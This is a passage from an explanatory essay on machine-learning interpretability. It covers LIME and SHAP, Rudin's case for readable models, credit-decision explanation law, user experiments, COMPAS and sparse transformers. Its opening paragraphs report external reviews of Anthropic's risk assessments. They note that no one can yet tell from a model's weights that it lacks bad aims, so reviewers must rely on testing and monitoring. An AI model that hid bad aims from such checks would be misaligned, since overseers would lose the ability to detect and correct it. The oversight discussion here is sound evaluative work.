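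Risk that is low because models have limited ability may rise as they improve. The review therefore supports a claim about the July 2026 models much better than a general claim about Anthropic's methods. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November about a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

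For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR had much more access for the November review. Reviewers with more access can catch mistakes and omissions, but nobody can yet tell from a large model's weights that it has no bad aims, so they too have to judge how well the tests and monitoring would have worked.

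### LIME, SHAP and Rudin's objection

Developers who must explain a single output often use LIME or SHAP, which need only black-box access. The shop's network is small enough for a developer to verify their explanations. The network outputs 1, meaning "check this order", if either the card or the address is foreign but not both, and 0 otherwise.

LIME fits its small linear model to the black box's outputs on variations of the case, with more weight on those closest to the original. Take an order with a foreign card and a foreign address, which gets 0. Changing either item to domestic gives 1. If LIME gives almost no weight to the order that differs in both respects, it arrives at

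output ≈ 2 − x₁ − x₂

This is right for three of the four kinds of order. For a wholly domestic order it gives 2, although the network gives 0.

SHAP starts from the average output, which is 0.5 if the four kinds of order are equally common. It then reveals the order's features one at a time and records how the average changes. Revealing that the card is foreign leaves the average at 0.5, because half of such orders get 1 and half get 0. Revealing that the address is also foreign lowers it to 0, so the address gets −0.5. If the address is revealed first, the card gets the −0.5. SHAP averages over both sequences, so each feature gets −0.25, and 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 gives the correct output of 0. Wholly domestic orders also get 0, but a manager might wrongly conclude from the negative values that foreign items make an order look safer and domestic ones riskier.

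Rudin argues that such explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and a person who can't tell which cases those are has reason to distrust both the explanation and the model. Rudin concludes that people should use a model they can read for high-stakes decisions.

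The shop example illustrates the first half of the argument. The rule "check the order if exactly one item is foreign" explains the network perfectly for these four kinds of order, so the shop could use the rule instead of the network. Nobody has such a rule for a large language model, so the choice is between an imperfect explanation and none.

An explanation can be useful without covering the whole model. The statement "You would have passed without the late payment" covers only two inputs, but it is exact, and the developer can check it by running the model on both. Approximate explanations can also reveal faults that people then confirm in other ways. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, trained a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, ten trusted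 the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and three did afterwards. The explanations only had to draw attention to the snow, whose effect anyone could then test with new photographs.

Rudin's objection is stronger when nobody makes such a check. An applicant who receives three reasons from SHAP can't run the lender's model, so she depends on the lender to test them, and they may include a suppressor variable.

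### The legal duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, an American lender that refuses an application must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, normally within 30 days. It isn't enough to say that her score was too low. The regulation's official commentary gives lenders some choice in how they select the reasons and what baseline they use. For example, a lender may compare her points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off.

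In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which make no exception for complex models. Because the duty falls on the lender, a company that only sells the model owes the applicant no notice under this rule, but lenders that buy the model need accurate reasons from the company.

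The European Union's data protection law applies directly to some developers. On 27 February 2025, its Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which calculates credit scores. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the company. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The duty to explain applied to the company because it had processed her data to produce the score, and it also applies to any user that makes such automated decisions.

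The Court added that giving the customer only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A lender with a readable formula must therefore still explain its decisions, and a lender with a neural network may be able to comply by rerunning it with changed data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

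The EU's AI Act adds further duties, some of which do not apply yet:

| Provision | What the model's user must do | What its maker must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, high-risk systems | Use the maker's instructions to interpret outputs | Design the system so that users can interpret its outputs, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law |
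| Article 50, transparency | Disclose deepfakes, among other things | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and mark generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86, right to explanation | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | No direct duty to the affected person | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards were late. The transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date, according to the law firm COBALT. But makers of systems already on the market had four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking generated content, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. "Transparency" in Article 50 means telling people that a machine is involved, so a company can comply fully without anyone understanding how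 the machine works.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear than it looks in the table. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A person refused credit may therefore have trouble relying on Article 86 before December 2027, but can already use the Dun & Bradstreet ruling if the decision was fully automated.

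## Whether transparent models help people and what they cost in accuracy

Lawmakers who require explanations assume that people benefit from seeing how a model works. Rudin's case for readable models also depends on their predicting about as well as black boxes. Researchers have tested both ideas, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Within each group, some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the rest saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts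 about each apartment. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments with known prices, each person went through twelve new ones. People with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

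| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People could predict the output of the visible two-feature model much better than that of any other model. The visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, even though it is simulatable in Lipton's sense. The participants who saw it apparently did not try to do the arithmetic.

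Participants who saw the simple visible model and those who saw the hidden eight-feature one made estimates that were about equally far from the model's predictions. The researchers had expected the first group to follow the model more closely, which would have improved their estimates because the model was more accurate than the people. That group did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All four groups with a model did better on ordinary apartments than the people without one.

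The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, the groups with a model moved away from its prediction by similar amounts, and people without a model came closest to the actual price.

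The main results held when 750 new participants did the same task with prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country. But the small difference in stated confidence was no longer significant.

A further 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they met the model. This let the researchers measure how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

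weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Again, people did not give significantly more weight to the simple visible model than to the hidden eight-feature one. They gave the same predictions about as much weight when the researchers attributed them to a human expert. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

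Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. They tested this on 800 more people by warning half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. This difference was no longer significant among people who got the warning.

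The participants were laypeople judging one kind of mistake by one model, so the result may not hold for doctors or judges. Although seeing the weights hindered people who had to judge one apartment after another, it helped the researchers, who were specialists looking for faults. They designed the trap apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, which would have been harder with a black box.

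### Data scientists and planted faults

Specialists don't always look for faults, however. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM, with its curve for each feature, and five had SHAP charts for a black box made of many decision trees.

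The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that the spike made sense. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

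A survey of 197 data scientists used the same models. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Participants with the GAM read their charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP. The mislabeled charts lowered participants' confidence in the model, especially among those with the GAM, but didn't change how ready they thought it was for use. Overall, about two-thirds rated its readiness highly.

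The comparison favours GAMs over SHAP charts, although each tool came with a different underlying model. It also helps explain why the asthma rule is so memorable, since doctors on the pneumonia project knew that the rule looked wrong, while many of these data scientists invented a reason why a strange pattern might be right.

### Experiments since 2025

In newer studies too, seeing into a model did not make people much more willing to use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. A GAM was available to help them, and about half saw its curves. Among those who had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model, 64% of those who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60% of those who did not. Chance could easily produce that difference. Letting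 people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

People who saw the curves had an average error of 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for those who did not. Given the spread of the errors, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 bicycles worse to 19 better, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect of this size reliably. The first group also saw the curves only once, before they started.

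Results on catching mistakes are more mixed. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied two-stage networks. A neural network first predicts whether each of a few named concepts is present, and a linear model then computes the answer from those concepts alone. In one task, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, helped by a model that used six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The researchers chose the emails so that the model was right about 80% of them.

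People working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw the model's answer were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw its concepts were right 83% of the time, which was not significantly better than seeing the answer alone. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was only just significant.

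People in this study saw different information from those in the apartment experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A person can check "time pressure" against the email in front of them, and a wrongly detected concept is a sign that the answer may be wrong too. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom is the same for every apartment, so people can't use it to tell when the model's answer may be wrong for an unusual one. In a second task, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. From both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that showing concepts alongside a model's answer helps only when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts, and actively try out changes to them.

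Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, report a more favourable result for "white-box" assistance. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. The black-box and "white-box" assistance used the same neural network, but the "white-box" version added post-hoc explanations, so the study tests those explanations and not a transparent model. When the professionals used the "white-box" version to review their finished work, their median performance at finding individual awakenings was about 30% better than with the black-box version, though the work took longer. The researchers scored people against the same clinical standard they had used to train the network, which favours anyone who agrees with the network.

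In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI's decisions and then tried to predict its decisions. Among those who saw fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of them could state the rule the AI used. Among those who saw explanations that were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule, but nine of them predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. Creel's point that a person can trace a calculation without understanding it therefore applies to ordinary users as well as developers.

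*Rules or Weights?* (2026) gave people either a model's weights or a decision tree's rules. With either, people were worse at working out what change would alter an output than at predicting the output. A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what to change, so a lender that prints its formula leaves her with the harder task.

### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict, and that readable models often predict as well as black boxes on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. When they do, developers have little reason to choose a black box, even if the benefits to users are modest.

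The argument starts from the observation that once an analyst has prepared such data well, logistic regression and short lists of rules tend to predict about as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model by Rudin and colleagues won one of the prizes.

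Accurate models that are simple enough to read may be common, because when data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well, as with the lender that recorded income twice. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Chance in the outcomes helps to make the set large. Suppose 70% of borrowers with a certain record repay, and nothing in the data shows which ones. Even the best possible model is wrong for 30% of them, and so is a rule that predicts they will all repay. Rudin presents this as a theory about many fields, and it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular dataset.

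Somebody still has to find the simple model, which can take a lot of computation. CORELS, a program for building short lists of rules, searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program prove it has found the best one without trying them all. On a dataset of several thousand defendants, the program took less than a minute.

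Rudin argues that the main advantage of readable models is that they help analysts find errors in the data, an advantage that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the records included cable accounts from the 1890s and free-text repair tickets. Different algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Correcting the data after reading the models improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

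This last step is less decisive than the others. An analyst can use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result, and Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to find out what accuracy is possible. In the grid project the most accurate models were simple, but another project might end differently. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. That stronger claim covers every high-stakes decision, so one good counterexample would refute it.

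### COMPAS

The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It draws on more than 130 factors. CORELS produced this alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
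- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and errors on the county's data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in 2018 with about 7,200 defendants from the same county. COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of them, and a linear model with only two features, age and the number of previous convictions, was correct for 66.8%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%.

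This is strong evidence that secrecy and a long questionnaire did not make COMPAS more accurate. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin considers it secret but not complicated. Dressel and Farid also trained a more flexible, non-linear model on seven features, and it predicted correctly for 65.2% of defendants. That result bears more directly on the trade-off between transparency and accuracy, and it supports Rudin. But all of these models are wrong about roughly a third of the defendants, and being able to read a model doesn't make it accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

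The long questionnaire also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, independently of one another, 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error, compared with 3% for the rule list's three inputs. The secrecy also hides what the score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

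Secrecy also made the public argument about race harder to settle. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of bias. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS probably does not depend on them linearly. A linear model would then make errors that are correlated with race, so race would seem to help predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. If the formula had been public, anyone could have checked whether race was an input, though not whether the score was fair.

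Scorecards can also give probabilities. Rudin shows one that uses five yes-or-no items to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. Four of them, such as being aged 18 to 24 or having at least two prior arrests, add a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A score of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so the scorecard is a logistic regression restricted to whole-number weights.

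### Benchmarks on tables

Broader comparisons find gaps that are usually small but not always zero. In the census experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the GAM's test accuracy was 0.907 and the black box's was 0.904. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a GAM, so the black box ranks 83 in 1,000 pairs of cases wrongly and the GAM 100. The study treats this as a real loss in performance and concludes that its results count somewhat against Rudin's position, because people could keep the black box and learn from explanations most of what the GAM would have shown them. But people who use a black box with explanations have to debug the explanations as well as the model, and the study describes a programming error, which its developers caught, that had inverted every LIME explanation.

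Older work on drug research found larger differences. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks. The average gap between the best black box and the main readable model was below five percentage points of accuracy and below 0.1 of AUC, which the paper describes as modest. A gap near the top of that range would still be much larger than the one between the GAM and the black box above, and could mean many missed compounds in a search for drugs.

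The accuracy gap also depends on which readable model the developer tries. Billa and colleagues compared readable models on 216 datasets but included no black boxes, so they didn't measure the gap itself. For targets that were quantities, they found a clear ranking led by explainable boosting machines, a kind of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For yes-or-no targets, no method was consistently best. A developer who tries only a plain linear model may therefore overestimate how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model.

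The strongest recent challenge comes from neural networks trained in advance on other tables. Noah Hollmann and colleagues described one in *Nature* in January 2025, called TabPFN, which they trained on millions of artificial datasets. It takes a whole new table of up to 10,000 rows as input and predicts the missing answers without further training. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939, and the best rival with standard settings, a collection of decision trees, averaged 0.752.

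This scale hides how small the lead may be in AUC. If the best and worst methods on a dataset have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85, a lead of 0.187 on this scale is a lead of 0.009 in AUC. Rankings also exaggerate small differences, since a model that wins by a tiny margin on every dataset ranks first on all of them. However, TabPFN shows that the best black boxes for small tables are still improving, so older findings of equal accuracy may not last.

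How much a gap in accuracy matters depends on the decision. If a black box makes one more correct decision in every hundred, a lender with 100,000 applicants makes 1,000 more correct decisions. The lender has to weigh that gain against the errors its staff would find only in a readable model, and no benchmark measures those errors.

### Why images and text are different

Rudin's argument starts from features that already mean something, but a pixel means almost nothing by itself. This badly limits a linear model that works from pixels. A person can recognise a cat in both a black-and-white photograph and its negative, which swaps light and dark. At each pixel, the two images average to the same medium grey. Because a linear score is a weighted sum plus a constant, the average of the two images' scores equals the score of a plain grey square. If the model correctly scores the grey square below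 its cut-off for cats, it must also score at least one of the two cat images below the cut-off.

The same difficulty arises when the cat moves to another part of the picture, since each weight belongs to a fixed position. Yann LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that even on small, centred images of handwritten digits, a linear model misread 12% of the test digits, while a small neural network misread 0.95%. Engineers can build better features by hand, but this has limits too. In a 2012 contest to recognise a thousand kinds of object, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct answer for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with hand-built features.

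A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, which is why a linear spam filter works. But a model that only counts words gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Adding a feature for every possible sequence of words would restore the order, but there are far too many sequences, and most would never appear in the training data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the gap between additive models and black boxes extremely large for images and language. For other data, it suggests training a GAM and checking whether it matches the black box. If it does, the developer has a readable model and may not need SHAP's explanations of the black box, though those explanations are then generally trustworthy too.

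### Networks built to be readable

For images, Rudin proposes making part of the network readable. One design learns typical parts of each class from the training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new picture, it finds the patches that most resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. The final sum is a linear model that anyone can read, but the similarities come from ordinary neural layers, so a person can see that the network matched two patches without knowing whether it matched their colour, their texture or something no human would notice.

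The concept models that Bogani and colleagues tested have the same structure, with a readable final sum over named concepts, whereas a linear probe's weights can't be interpreted until somebody names the neurons. But the designers of a concept model have to choose the concepts and label examples of them in advance. With six concepts, the bird model correctly classified 81.4% of test pictures of only two species.

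In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make whole language models simpler. They trained small models on computer code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then had few connections, so the researchers could trace how the model did simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, another recorded whether they were single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text.

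On such tasks, the necessary parts of a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with similar overall performance. Setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size easier to read but less capable. Larger sparse models improved on both measures, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. All the sparse models were far less capable than the chatbots of the time.

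Other developers route a language model's computation through named concepts. The company Guide Labs released one such model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026 and said that it reached about 90% of the capability of comparable models. By that figure, it loses much less capability than the sparse models do, but it is also less transparent. No list of named concepts covers everything that can appear in a text, so the model also learns concepts that nobody named beforehand. As with the bird pictures, a reader can see which concepts the model used but not the computation that selected them.

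### Reliability as a substitute

If transparent models are less accurate in some fields, perhaps thorough testing can replace transparency there. Cynthia Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin describe a meeting in 2018 where audience members had to imagine that they needed cancer surgery and choose between two surgeons. One was a human who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of causing death, and the other was a robot that could explain nothing and had a 2% chance of failure. All but one person chose the robot. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and patients were right to take it because experience showed that it worked.

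Rudin and Radin reply that the choice assumes, without proof, that the robot has to be a black box. If a readable robot could be just as safe, the audience should have demanded one. This is a good answer where readable models perform as well as black boxes, as they often do on tabular data. It doesn't help someone choosing a chatbot today, because no readable language model performs nearly as well as the best black-box ones.

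Rudin's other answer, which applies more widely, is that trusting a tested black box also requires trusting that the test data resemble the cases it will be used on. Researchers led by John Zech found that a neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which some machines print on the image. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word is a real clue in one hospital but may mislead in another. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's secret model, which rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars.

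The experiments with people suggest that Rudin is too optimistic in writing that nobody could have missed the X-ray problem with an interpretable model. Seven of 11 data scientists failed to question a spike at age 38 that was plain on their charts. A readable model lets people catch such a fault, but whether they do depends on what they know and whether anyone has asked them to look.

Testing works best as a substitute for transparency when users keep measuring results and mistakes soon become visible. A hospital can count the deaths after robotic surgery. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have, so it can't measure how many of its refusals were mistakes. A readable formula at least lets the lender and the applicant argue about whether the grounds for refusal make sense.

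Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A lender could comply by fitting a GAM to its existing records. A chatbot developer would have to report a large accuracy gap between its model and any readable one.
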